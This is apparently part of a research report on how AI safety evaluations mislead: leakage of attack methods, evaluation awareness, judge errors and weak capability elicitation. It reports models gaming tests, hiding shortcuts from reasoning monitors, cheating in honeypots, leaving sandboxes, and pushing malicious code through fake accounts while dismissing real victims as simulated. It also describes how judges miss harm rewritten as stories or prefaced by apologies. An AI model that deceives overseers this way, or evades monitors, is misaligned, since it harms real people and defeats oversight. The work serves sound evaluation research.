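A developer can keep every test prompt out of training and still train on the test's method. One example is R2D2, a 2024 defense that trained a model to withstand GCG. GCG is an automated attack that searches for text that makes the model likely to begin its response with a particular compliant phrase. The R2D2 model resisted GCG much better than it resisted attacks that work differently.

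A model can defeat such an attack by becoming less likely to use the phrase, without becoming much less willing to help with the harmful request. Beyer and colleagues found that a small error in where the attack expected spaces in the model's response lowered the attack's success rate by 28%, although the model was no safer. A low success rate can therefore mean that the attack targeted the wrong opening words.

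Suppose a defense lowers the success rate of the attack used in training from 60% to 5%, but lowers the success rate of an unrelated attack only from 60% to 50%. If the two attacks work independently, someone who tries both will succeed about 52% of the time. A system card that reports only the first attack would show 5%, about a tenth of that rate.

Testers can avoid this by holding out attacks as well as prompts. For half of GPT-6 Astra's jailbreak test, as described earlier, OpenAI used an attacker model that had supplied no training data. Publishing separate results for the familiar and unfamiliar attackers would let readers see how much of a model's robustness depends on earlier training on the same attack. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks go further, because the attacker searches for the defense's remaining weaknesses.

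### Safety measures used as training signals

Developers often look for misbehavior by reading a model's written reasoning, the text that many models produce before they act or answer. The rate of misbehavior found this way is

s × m,

where s is how often the model misbehaves and m is the probability that it mentions the misbehavior in its reasoning. If a developer penalizes the model whenever its reasoning mentions misbehavior, training can lower the measured rate by reducing either s or m, but only a reduction in s makes the model safer.

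*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If those two percentages are shares of all the shortcuts the model took, the total fell by about 45%, and the number of hidden shortcuts rose by about three quarters. If they are shares of all tasks, the total fell by less than 30%, if it fell at all. Either way, someone who read only the reasoning would have overestimated the improvement and had more trouble finding the remaining shortcuts. Dragan and Popa use the episode to illustrate why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

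The same problem arises when one automated judge scores responses both in training and in the final test. Suppose 10% of a model's responses are harmful and the judge misses a tenth of those. Before training, the test shows a harm rate of 9%, which is nearly right. The developer then trains the model until the judge flags nothing. The test now shows 0%, but the model may still produce the 1% of harmful responses that the judge missed, and may even produce more of them, since the judge never penalized them. A second judge not used in training would help, provided it does not miss the same responses.

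### Models that recognize tests

Unlike the other kinds of leakage, evaluation awareness can arise without any training on the test. A scenario may seem too dramatic, a company's files may contradict each other, or a request may look like many that researchers have published. A model that notices these signs of a test may behave differently than it would with real users.

Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised when it was being tested, and that it had told researchers, "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening." For Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic decided not to publish full results from a set of scenarios designed to tempt the model into blackmail, attempted murder or framing someone for a crime. The system card, quoted by Willison (2025), explains that the model often wrote that it was in a test. Because the set consisted of many similar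 variants of three scenarios, Anthropic expected that the model also recognised the test in variants where it didn't say so. Running more variants therefore added little information, just as near-copies of a prompt add little to a refusal test.

#### Current measurements

Researchers can measure evaluation awareness by counting how often a model writes that it may be in a test, but these counts are easy to misread. According to hugobowne's notes in *Evaluation Awareness*, Claude Mythos Preview made about 30% more such remarks than Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed the increase mainly to more refusals and to how the model phrased them, and less to any large change in how it reasoned about tests. The counts also miss cases where a model suspects a test without saying so. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 shows significant rates of evaluation awareness and does not always voice it.

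*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK government's testers at UK AISI, reports that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), OpenAI says that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested.

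Anthropic's own figure for Claude Mythos 5.2 is much lower because it measures something narrower. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the method. An investigator uses tools that read the model's internal activity while it works through a test conversation. A judge then scores the conversation from 1 to 10. Scores of 2 to 5 mean the signs of awareness are weak or unconnected to anything the model does, and scores of 6 or more mean awareness is connected to a specific choice or action. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of conversations, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Claude Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Claude Opus 5.

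A model could therefore consider that it might be in a test 96% of the time and let that thought influence its actions 43% of the time. The two figures also come from different tests, and neither shows whether the influence made the model behave better or worse. Anthropic says that Mythos 5.2's frequent suspicion makes its behavior in real use harder to predict, but cheema complains that the system card contains little or no estimate of the effect's size or even its direction.

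#### When awareness biases a result

A model that recognizes every test still gives accurate results if it behaves as it would outside the test. Cheema calls this property evaluation invariance, and Anthropic asks for it in Claude's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave.

A simple formula shows what a tester needs to know. Let r₁ be the model's harm rate when it believes it is being tested and r₀ the rate when it does not. Let a be the share of test cases in which it believes this, and b the corresponding share in real use. If nothing else differs between the test and real use, the measured harm rate minus the real one is

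(a − b) × (r₁ − r₀).

Suppose a model classifies 96% of test cases and 10% of real cases as tests, and gives harmful responses 1% of the time when it classifies a case as a test and 5% of the time when it does not. Its harm rate will be 1.2% in the test but 4.6% in real use.

The bias disappears if the model behaves the same whether or not it suspects a test, or if it suspects a test equally often in evaluation and in deployment. A model that constantly suspects tests, even when talking to real users, may therefore be easier to assess than one that can tell tests from real use. The bias can also change sign, because a model may take more risks when it thinks nothing is real.

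A clean result is also weaker evidence when the model often recognises that it is being tested. If a tester observes no harm in 500 cases, but the model believed it was in a test in 96% of them, only 20 cases provide evidence about how it behaves when it believes the situation is real. The 95% upper limit on the harm rate is 14% for those 20 cases, compared with 0.6% for all 500.

#### Experiments that raise or lower awareness

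To find out whether r₁ and r₀ differ, researchers can change how strongly a model believes it is being tested while keeping the task the same. The easiest way to strengthen that belief is to tell the model it is being tested. peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026) reports doing this in a honeypot, a test environment with a planted opportunity to cheat. Adding one sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Claude Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%.

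This result also bears on Mythos 5.2, because Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model with stronger safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The result shows that the model can behave much better when told about the test. But the sentence may also have worked as a hint to behave well, and evaluators do not normally disclose a test so openly. peralice, who did the work within a couple of days, calls it very tentative.

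The 34% may underestimate how often the model cheats when it suspects nothing, because it may have recognized the honeypot in some runs even without the added sentence. If it recognized the honeypot in 43% of those runs (to borrow Anthropic's figure) and cheated in 7% of the ones where it did, it must have cheated in 54% of the others.

In a second comparison by peralice, on a larger set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming benchmark task with exploitable flaws that no one had planted as a trap. From this and from reading the model's solutions, peralice concludes that Fable 5.2 misleads users and exploits weak grading about as much as Opus 5.5, and that it has improved greatly only on recognizable traps. One ordinary task is weak evidence for this, but it suggests a useful check. If a model behaves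 well in honeypots but badly when the same opportunity arises by accident, its honeypot score is too reassuring.

Reducing a model's awareness that it is being tested requires access to its internals. In a technique called steering, researchers identify the pattern of internal activity that accompanies the thought of being tested and suppress it while the model works. When Anthropic did this to Claude Mythos Preview, the model behaved slightly worse. Doing the same to Claude Opus 4.7 increased deception by more than it had in earlier models. In both cases, awareness of being tested had made the results look better.

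The size of these effects is uncertain. If steering removes only part of the model's test awareness, it will understate the effect of that awareness. If it disrupts other processing, it may make the behavior worse for unrelated reasons. Researchers can check for such disruption by suppressing an unrelated internal pattern equally strongly and comparing the results.

#### When a model treats real people as simulated

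An incident in July 2026 shows that a model's belief that it is being tested can also lead to harm. During a UK AISI cybersecurity evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into software used outside the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving the code.

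*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated people who were part of the evaluation. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly, though less often.

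Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat harmful behavior in a test as important evidence, even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. In their experiments, the model's stated belief did not reliably match its answers when asked about the same situation, which weakens a developer's case for dismissing the behavior on the grounds that the model knew nothing was real.

Excluding only the harmful runs would also bias the test. Suppose a model suspects a simulation in nearly all of 200 runs and behaves harmfully in 10 of them. If the tester excludes those 10 because the model was suspicious but keeps the others, the measured harm rate falls from 5% to zero. A tester who excludes runs for this reason also has to exclude the harmless runs in which the model was suspicious.

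#### Better training or better detection?

Models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better in these tests. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether this is due to improved training or to the models' awareness that they were being evaluated.

Some of Anthropic's figures allow a rough check. The company ran its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment they were not supposed to leave. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%. If test awareness alone caused the drop, and the models never broke the rules when they suspected a test, the share of scenarios in which the model suspected nothing must have fallen about thirteenfold.

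Anthropic's internal measure shows no recent change of that size. The share of conversations in which awareness did not influence the model fell only from 65% for Mythos 5.1 to 57% for Mythos 5.2. But UK AISI found that Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility of a test in 96% of cases, leaving only 4% in which it did not. If Mythos 5 considered it in only half of cases, awareness could account for the whole improvement. The right explanation depends on whether merely considering the possibility is enough to change the model's behavior. Anthropic could find out by repeating the sandbox test with the model's suspicion suppressed.

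### Remedies and their costs

#### Private test sets

Keeping prompts secret prevents developers from training on them, whether by accident or on purpose. But an outside tester who runs secret prompts on a commercial model sends them to the developer's servers, so the tester needs an agreement that the developer will not keep or train on them. Even without training on the prompts, a developer who repeatedly adjusts a model and checks it against the same secret set gradually fits the model to that set.

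When prompts are private, readers cannot check them for duplicates, easy wording or mislabeled requests such as the ones about dating apps. Results are also hard to compare. Beyer and colleagues note that even AI companies with large internal sets use public ones so that others can compare their results with academic work. But the public sets are often too small. By the same paper's calculation, key results in a 2024 study by Guan and colleagues would have been statistically inconclusive on public data alone. A tester could restore some transparency by publishing a random tenth of the prompts and replacing them with new ones in the private set.

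#### Rotated prompts

Testers can also replace the whole set of prompts regularly and publish each set when they retire it. Readers can then inspect the old prompts, and leaked copies of them don't affect new results. But a new set may be easier or harder than the last, so a change in the score may reflect the prompts rather than the model.

Running two models on both editions separates these effects. In this invented example, the developer trained the old model before either edition existed and the new model after the first had become public:

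| Harm rate | First edition | Second edition |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 4% | 6% |
| New model | 1% | 5.5% |

The old model's results show that the second edition is harder. The new model's harm rate seems to be three quarters lower than the old model's on the first edition, but it is only about a twelfth lower on the second. Most of the improvement is therefore specific to the public prompts, which is what leakage would produce. This comparison requires access to the old model, but developers often withdraw old models.

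#### Tests built from real use

Prompts from real conversations lack the patterns typical of prompts written for tests, so a model has fewer signs that it is being tested. OpenAI's method of replaying past conversations with a new model, described earlier, uses such prompts. The main drawbacks are privacy and the number of conversations a developer has to search. If one conversation in 2,000 contains a relevant harmful request, a developer has to search a million to collect 500. An automated filter can do the searching, but if it finds only the bluntly worded requests, the resulting test set will be too easy.

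Outside testers rarely have access to a developer's traffic, so they must rely on public collections of chats, which can leak like any other public data. Realistic tests are also harder to build for models that act through software tools, because replaying a task requires more than text. It requires files, websites and programs that respond to whatever the model does. AIAIAI.FYI advises people who build such environments to make the data and tool responses realistic, because inconsistencies can reveal to the model that it is being tested.

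Monitoring a model in actual use avoids simulation altogether. In addition to running fixed tests, OpenAI monitors its models during training and internal use and uses automated auditors to look for misbehavior. But monitoring can detect harm only once the model has begun to act, and it often depends on reading the model's reasoning. UK AISI finds that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Training against what a model writes in its reasoning would weaken them further.

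#### Reporting the effect of awareness

More capable models might recognize any test set. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limitation of its risk assessment that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. Developers can still measure how much this awareness affects results if they run the same test twice, once as usual and once while suppressing the model's suspicion that it is being tested. They can then publish both harm rates.

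The number of runs needed depends on how rare the harm is. Detecting a difference between harm rates of 1% and 5% with 80% power takes about 280 independent runs in each condition, which is practical for most tests. For rates of 0.1% and 0.5%, it takes about 2,900. Long tasks in simulated companies can be expensive to run that many times, and only the developer, or a tester with access to the model's internal workings, can do the steering. Outside testers can still make the opposite change by telling the model that it is being tested. If the harm rate drops sharply, the original result depended partly on how far the model recognised the test, and the rate in real use may be higher than the test showed.

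## Errors in scoring responses

Judges overlook some harmful responses, which makes a model look safer than it is, and flag some harmless ones, which makes it look more dangerous. Many judges make both errors in the same test.

### Four kinds of judge

The simplest judge is a keyword rule, which counts every response as harmful unless it contains a refusal phrase such as "I cannot help." A trained classifier is a model fine-tuned on labeled examples to tell harmful responses from harmless ones. Meta's Llama Guard and the classifier released with HarmBench are two common ones. A prompted judge is a general-purpose model that testers give written instructions for grading responses. People can also read the responses, but this is slow and expensive when there are thousands.

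*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers in which researchers tried to make language models misbehave. To score responses, about half of the papers used trained classifiers, 46% used prompted judges, 18% used keyword rules and 17% used people, often in combination. Only five papers developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none, so in many studies the definition of harm is whatever the judge applies.

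Judges use quite different criteria. A keyword rule checks only whether the model refused. The HarmBench classifier checks for an unambiguous instance of what the user requested, and Llama Guard checks for text that is unsafe in itself. In one of Wan and colleagues' tests, a Llama 3 model answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear. Llama Guard and OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged the story for violence, while the HarmBench classifier treated it as parody.

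People also find some responses hard to classify. For *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two raters labeled a sample of 240 responses that deliberately included many on which automated judges had disagreed. After settling their differences, the raters considered only 132 responses clearly safe or clearly harmful. Classification also depends on what the rater knows. Wan and colleagues note that an annotator who can program can check whether code would work, but may accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country. A "true" harm rate is therefore the rate that people who know the subject find when they apply a stated definition.

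### How judge errors change the measured rate

Let α be the true share of responses that are harmful. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful responses it catches, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless responses it wrongly flags. Caught harm makes up TPR × α of all responses, and false alarms make up FPR × (1 − α). The expected measured rate is the sum:

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

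Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how a judge can make two equally unsafe models appear different. Both models give harmful responses half the time. On the first model's responses, the judge has a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16, so the measured rate of harmful responses is 0.38 + 0.08 = 0.46. On the second model's responses, the judge has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30, so the measured rate is 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60.

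The judge scores 80% of each model's responses correctly, so a tester who checked only its accuracy would find nothing wrong. But it tends to miss harmful responses from the first model and flag harmless ones from the second, which makes the first model look 14 points safer.

Some judges make more errors on one model than on others. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which a rule-based judge and a GPT-4 judge both often mistook the older model Claude 2.1's distinctive way of responding safely for harm. The same judges rarely made this mistake with other models.

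### Correcting a measured rate

If a tester knows the judge's error rates, solving the formula for α gives the true rate:

α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

For the two models above, this gives (0.46 − 0.16)/0.60 and (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60, both equal to 0.5. Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978 for disease screening, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapted it to AI judges. The paper's examples concern correct and incorrect answers, but the mathematics is the same for harmful and harmless ones.

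In practice, the tester has to estimate TPR and FPR by comparing the judge's verdicts with human labels, which adds uncertainty. If m is the measured rate on n responses, and people have labeled n₁ harmful and n₀ harmless responses, the standard error of the corrected rate is approximately

√[ m(1−m)/n + (1−α)² × FPR(1−FPR)/n₀ + α² × TPR(1−TPR)/n₁ ] / (TPR − FPR).

Suppose a judge flags 25 of 500 responses, or 5%, as harmful. In a separate check against human labels, it caught 80 of 100 harmful responses and wrongly flagged 3 of 100 harmless ones. The corrected harm rate is (5% − 3%)/(80% − 3%), or 2.6%. With the small-sample adjustments that Lee and colleagues recommend, the 95% interval runs from zero to about 7%. Treating the judge as perfect would have given an interval of about 3% to 7%, which excludes the corrected estimate.

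Most of this uncertainty comes from the FPR, because 3 false alarms in 100 are compatible with a rate from 0.6% to 8.5%. When harm is rare, people should therefore label many more harmless responses than harmful ones. Lee and colleagues derive a rule for the split, which gives about seven harmless responses for every harmful one in this example.

#### When the correction fails

The correction divides by TPR − FPR, so it is unstable when the judge can barely tell harmful responses from harmless ones. With a TPR of 0.30 and an FPR of 0.20, a one-percentage-point error in the measured rate becomes a ten-percentage-point error in the corrected rate.

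It also fails when the judge flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which studied judges of AI agents that handle transactions, points out that a flag rate of 0% puts no limit on the true rate without independent data such as human labels. The responses may all be harmless, or the judge may have missed every harmful one.

The most tempting mistake is to correct one model's score using a judge's error rates measured on another. Lee and colleagues show that this correction works even if the models' harm rates differ, as long as the judge's TPR and FPR are the same for both. If the TPR or FPR differs, the correction can increase the error. In the example from Chouldechova and colleagues, correcting the second model's score with the judge's error rates on the first gives a corrected rate of (0.60 − 0.16)/0.60, or 73%, which widens the false gap between the models from 14 points to 23.

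*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found a similar failure in real data, although the data came from exam questions, not safety tests. On biology questions, one model was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than another. One judge's raw verdicts put the better model 12.7 points behind, and a correction that assumed the judge had the same error rates for both models put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 49 to 19 points behind. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence but widened the interval to between 64 points behind and 53 points ahead. The judge was too inaccurate for any version of this correction to give a useful answer.

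### Harm that judges miss

A judge's verdict may depend on a response's style as well as its content. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested this with 100 responses, half of which a majority of three people considered harmful. The researchers had a language model rewrite each response as a bulleted list, a news report or a story, and asked a person to label the new versions without seeing the original labels. The labels hardly changed, so the rewriting had preserved the harmful content.

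Lists made little difference to the four classifiers, but stories caused three of them to miss more harmful responses. The share that the HarmBench classifier missed rose from 12% to 36%. It rose from 50% to 70% for ShieldGemma, a classifier from Google, and from 2% to 12% for WildGuard, another open classifier. Llama Guard missed slightly fewer harmful responses but raised more false alarms.

The HarmBench classifier's increase of 24 points amounts to only 12 of the 50 harmful responses, so its exact size is uncertain. But in this sample, rewriting the responses as stories lowers the classifier's measured harm rate from 55% to 39%, while the true rate stays at 50%. A developer whose new model wrote in a more literary style could therefore report a large safety improvement that had not occurred.

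#### Apologies and refusals

Models usually apologize when they refuse, so a judge can learn to treat an apology as a sign of safety. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) gave 11 prompted judges pairs of responses that were identical except for an apology added to the start of one. The judges had to say which response was safer or declare a tie. A tie was always the right answer, but GPT-4 Turbo chose the apologetic version almost every time. Most of the other judges also favored it, but Command R clearly preferred the version without an apology.

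The effect was smaller in a more realistic test, in which the judges compared responses from two different models. Adding apologies to all of one model's responses changed that model's win rate by at most 15 percentage points. These experiments measured preferences between two responses, so they do not show how much an apology would lower a measured harm rate.

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, comes closer to measuring that. Gao compared four judges with the majority verdict of three people on 596 responses, about 270 of which were harmful. The rates below follow from Gao's published figures:

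| Judge | Harmful responses caught | Harmless responses flagged | Measured harm rate (true rate 45%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 97% | 16% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, prompted | 65% | 13% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 17% | 1% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, prompted | 6% | 1% | 3% |

A paper that used the smallest judge would have reported that 3% of responses were harmful when nearly half were. Gao then added a sentence of refusal to the start of harmful responses that the judges had correctly marked as harmful. This changed 39% to 88% of the prompted judges' verdicts to harmless, depending on the model, compared with 0.4% of the HarmBench classifier's. When two human annotators checked 80 altered responses that a judge had wrongly marked as harmless, the opening refusal misled one of them twice.

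The prompted judges in this study were small, compressed models, and Gao did not tune their instructions, so stronger judges may well do better. The HarmBench classifier also had an advantage because the 596 responses came from the set its developers used to validate it.

Missed harm matters most when a judge flags nothing. When a judge flags none of 500 responses, the 95% upper limit on the harm rate is 0.6% only if the judge catches every harmful response. Otherwise, the tester has to divide that limit by the judge's TPR. With the rates in the table, the limit would be 0.9% for Phi-3.5-mini, 3.4% for the larger Qwen model and 10% for the smaller one.

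#### Harms and policies that judges handle badly

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that prompted judges are generally poor at recognizing unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better at recognizing explicit harms such as violence. A model can score better on financial advice than on violence because the judge misses more of the unsafe financial advice.

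An LLM judge may fail to apply a policy even when the policy is written into its instructions. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges and found that they rarely changed their verdicts when the context or the stated definition of safety conflicted with what they already treated as safe. If a company bans something that the judge treats as acceptable, the judge is likely to miss violations.

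### Harmless responses that judges flag

The largest of these audits found many false alarms. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues sent harmful requests to four open models in five ways, including sending them unaltered. An automated judge based on StrongREJECT screened the responses, and people then labeled 6,642 of those it had flagged.

The researchers tested four other judges on a subset in which half the responses were harmful and half harmless. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. For example, the HarmBench classifier was right about responses to unaltered requests 45% of the time for one model and 58% for another.

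The screening had already removed most plain refusals, which are easy to classify, and left the responses most likely to confuse a judge. The result therefore does not show that judges are close to guessing in an ordinary test. Because of the screening, people also never saw the responses that the first judge had passed as safe, so the study cannot measure how many harmful responses that judge missed.

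The paper's count of false alarms also needs checking before anyone relies on it. The paper reports 1,437 harmful responses as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, but 1,437 is 22% of the combined total of 6,642. False alarms therefore made up about 78% of the flagged responses if the counts are right, or 22% if the percentages are. The paper also reports that the number of responses falls as the harm score rises, which fits the counts better. The researchers have released their data, so others can check.

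People labeled a response as harmful if the model partly complied, even if its instructions would not have worked. Under a stricter definition that required the response to be useful to an attacker, still more of the flagged responses would have counted as false alarms.

One method in the study sends up to 10,000 slightly altered versions of a request, which gives false alarms many chances to count as successes. In one comparison, this method had the highest attack success rate of the methods tested, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms.

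#### Why testers should also check unflagged responses

Schwinn and colleagues made this correction by multiplying the success rate by the judge's precision, which is the share of flagged responses that are truly harmful. Gao recommends the same step. The correction removes false alarms but cannot add back harmful responses the judge missed, so it can only lower the measured rate. For Phi-3.5-mini in Gao's data, it would lower the rate from 36% to 29%, further from the true 45%. Gao acknowledges that it does not help with judges that miss many harmful responses.

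A tester can deal with both errors by having people label some of the unflagged responses too. Suppose a judge flags 100 of 10,000 responses, and people find that 60 of the 100 are harmful. They also read 300 random responses from the other 9,900 and find none harmful. By the rule of three, up to 1% of the unflagged responses, or about 99, could be harmful. The harm rate in the test is therefore between 0.6% and about 1.6%. If people had read only the flagged responses, the tester would have no upper limit on the harm rate.

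### Different judges on the same responses

Wan and colleagues measured both kinds of error in one experiment. They used an automated attack on two older Llama models with all 520 AdvBench requests, and one researcher labeled all 1,040 responses. By that researcher's labels, 48 responses were harmful, a rate of 4.6%. Four of the eight judges they tested gave these results:

| Judge | Harmful responses missed (of 48) | Harmless responses flagged (of 992) | Measured harm rate |
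|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rule | 7 | 27 | 6.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 6.3% |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 3.2% |
| OpenAI moderation classifier | 35 | 45 | 5.6% |

OpenAI's classifier missed nearly three quarters of the harmful responses, but it still came closer to the true rate than Llama Guard did because its false alarms happened to offset the misses. A plausible measured rate is therefore poor evidence that the judge labels responses correctly.

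The choice of judge also changed which model looked safer. The HarmBench classifier gave Llama 2 a harm rate of 4.4% and Llama 3 a rate of 1.9%, partly because it missed 14 of Llama 3's responses to requests for misinformation such as fake news. OpenAI's classifier gave Llama 2 a rate of 3.5% and Llama 3 a rate of 7.7%, mainly because it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. The rates based on human labels were similar, at 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3.

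When a judge scores responses from 1 to 5, the tester also has to choose the lowest score that counts as harmful. Some papers use 3 and others use 5. With one such judge, Wan and colleagues found a harm rate of 4.6% when they counted scores of 3 or more, and 1.3% when they counted only scores of 5.

Large differences are safer to report. All eight judges rated a second attack, which disables refusals inside the model, as far more successful than the first. The gap ranged from 58 to 91 percentage points, depending on the judge.

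Beyer and colleagues write that the main weaknesses of safety evaluations include the use of many different judges, judge biases that depend on the model or the attack, and a lack of manual checks. Success rates scored by different judges should therefore not be ranked together.

Even one judge can create a difference that people do not see. In the experiment by Wan and colleagues, the gap between the two Llama models was statistically significant with the labels from OpenAI's classifier (p = 0.03, adjusted for the number of comparisons) but not with the human labels (p = 0.66).

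#### Does agreement between judges help?

High agreement between judges can be falsely reassuring because most responses are easy to judge. *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that Llama Guard and a judge based on a DeepSeek model agreed on 90% of 400 responses, but the DeepSeek-based judge passed 26 of the 62 responses that Llama Guard classified as unsafe.

Using several judges does not fully solve the problem either, because judges that share the same weaknesses will confirm each other's mistakes. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that panels of judges agreed better with people and were less easily misled by superficial wording, but it still affected them. Schwinn and colleagues found that for some kinds of request, judges were nearly unanimous and consistently wrong.

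#### How one classifier's error rates vary

Even for a single judge, error rates vary widely from one set of responses to another. Three of the audits measured how often a HarmBench classifier made each kind of mistake:

| Audit | Harmful responses missed | Harmless responses flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gao | 3% | 16% |
| Eiras and colleagues, original responses | 12% | 22% |
| Eiras and colleagues, rewritten as stories | 36% | 14% |
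| Wan and colleagues | 44% | 0.6% |

Some of the variation comes from different human definitions of harm, and some from the mix of responses. Plain refusals rarely cause false alarms, so a judge will have a low FPR on a test full of them. A tester therefore has to estimate a judge's error rates from human labels on the test in question, rather than take them from a published audit. Using Gao's error rates to correct the 3.2% harm rate that this classifier measured for Wan and colleagues would give about minus 16%.

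### Which way scoring errors push

Whether a judge over-counts or under-counts depends on the true harm rate as well as on the judge. False alarms and missed harm cancel out when the true rate is

FPR / (FPR + 1 − TPR).

Lee and colleagues show that the measured harm rate is too high when the true rate is below this point and too low when it is above. On the responses from Wan and colleagues, the point is about 24% for Llama Guard and 1.4% for the HarmBench classifier. Llama Guard would therefore make most models look worse than they are in a refusal test, where harm rates are usually a few percent or less. The HarmBench classifier would make a model look safer than it is at any harm rate above 1.4%.

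Jailbreak tests with a single attempt often have high harm rates, so missed harm tends to outweigh false alarms and make the results look too reassuring. When a tester allows many attempts, false alarms accumulate and make the model look less safe. If the judge flags no harm at all, it has raised no false alarms, so any errors can only have made the model look safer.

When comparing models, a tester can find the direction of the error only by having people label responses from each model. Even if a judge has the same error rates on both models, the measured difference between them will be smaller than the true one, because it equals the true difference multiplied by the judge's true positive rate minus its false positive rate. For OpenAI's classifier in the experiment by Wan and colleagues, that factor is about 0.23. If the true harm rate rose from 5% in an old model to 9% in a new one, the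 measured rate would rise by less than one percentage point.

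## Capability tests that do not draw out what a model can do

Failing a dangerous-capability test is evidence that a model lacks the capability only if a capable model would probably have passed. Models also fail because they refuse, run out of time, lack a tool or face a task that nobody could complete. A developer may mistake these failures for a lack of capability.

### What one failure is worth

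Kaur's likelihood ratio applies to failed capability tests as well as to failed attacks. Let q₁ be the probability that a test gets a success from a capable model, and q₀ the probability that it gets one from an incapable model, for example through a lucky guess or a scoring mistake. One failure then divides the odds that the model is capable by

(1 − q₀) / (1 − q₁).

Kaur converts this factor to bits, where each bit halves the odds. The first three rows below use Kaur's illustrative rates:

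| Capable models that pass | Incapable models that pass | Bits from one failure | Odds of capability divided by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 3.17 | 9 |
| 90% | 85% | 0.58 | 1.5 |
| 90% | 90% | 0 | 1 |
| 45% | 10% | 0.71 | 1.6 |
| 0% | 0% | 0 | 1 |

In the first row, a tester who began with even odds would end up thinking there is a 10% chance that the model is capable. In the third, both kinds of model pass equally often, so a failure provides no information. The last row describes a broken task, which no model can pass.

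Repeating the test adds evidence only if the attempts are independent. Two independent failures in the first row give 6.3 bits, but if the test environment lacks a necessary tool, a hundred failures give no more evidence than one.

To measure q₁, a tester has to run the same test on a positive control, a model known to have the capability. Kaur writes that AI companies routinely build such models but almost never report how often they pass the test. The control also needs enough runs. If it passes 9 times out of 10, the exact 95% interval for q₁ is about 55% to nearly 100%. If q₁ is 55% and q₀ is still 10%, one failure by the model under test gives 1 bit of evidence instead of 3.17.

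For the most advanced capabilities, there may be no existing model that can serve as a control. A human expert can partly fill the gap by completing the task with the same tools and instructions, which shows that the task is possible. Testers can also train a capable model to show an ability only when its prompt contains a password, then check whether their methods draw out the ability without the password.

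### Refusals counted as failures

AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* examined 6,390 records from the institute's own cybersecurity tests, in which nine models attempted 71 tasks ten times each. One model, which AISI calls B4, did not engage with the task in at least 30% of its attempts. In those records, 95% of its messages were variations on an apology and a refusal, which it typically entered with the tool for submitting answers. AISI concluded that it could not tell whether B4 could solve the tasks it had refused.

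Other models began a task and then stopped, declared it impossible or asked the user for help. These "soft refusals" are harder to interpret, since a model may also give up when it cannot do the task.

The effect on the score depends on how the refusals are distributed across tasks. AISI counts a task as solved if any of the ten attempts succeeds. Suppose a model succeeds in 20% of the attempts it doesn't refuse. If it never refuses, it will solve 89% of tasks. If it refuses 30% of attempts at random, it will solve 78%. If it always refuses the same 30% of tasks, it will solve 62%, and more attempts won't help with the tasks it refuses.

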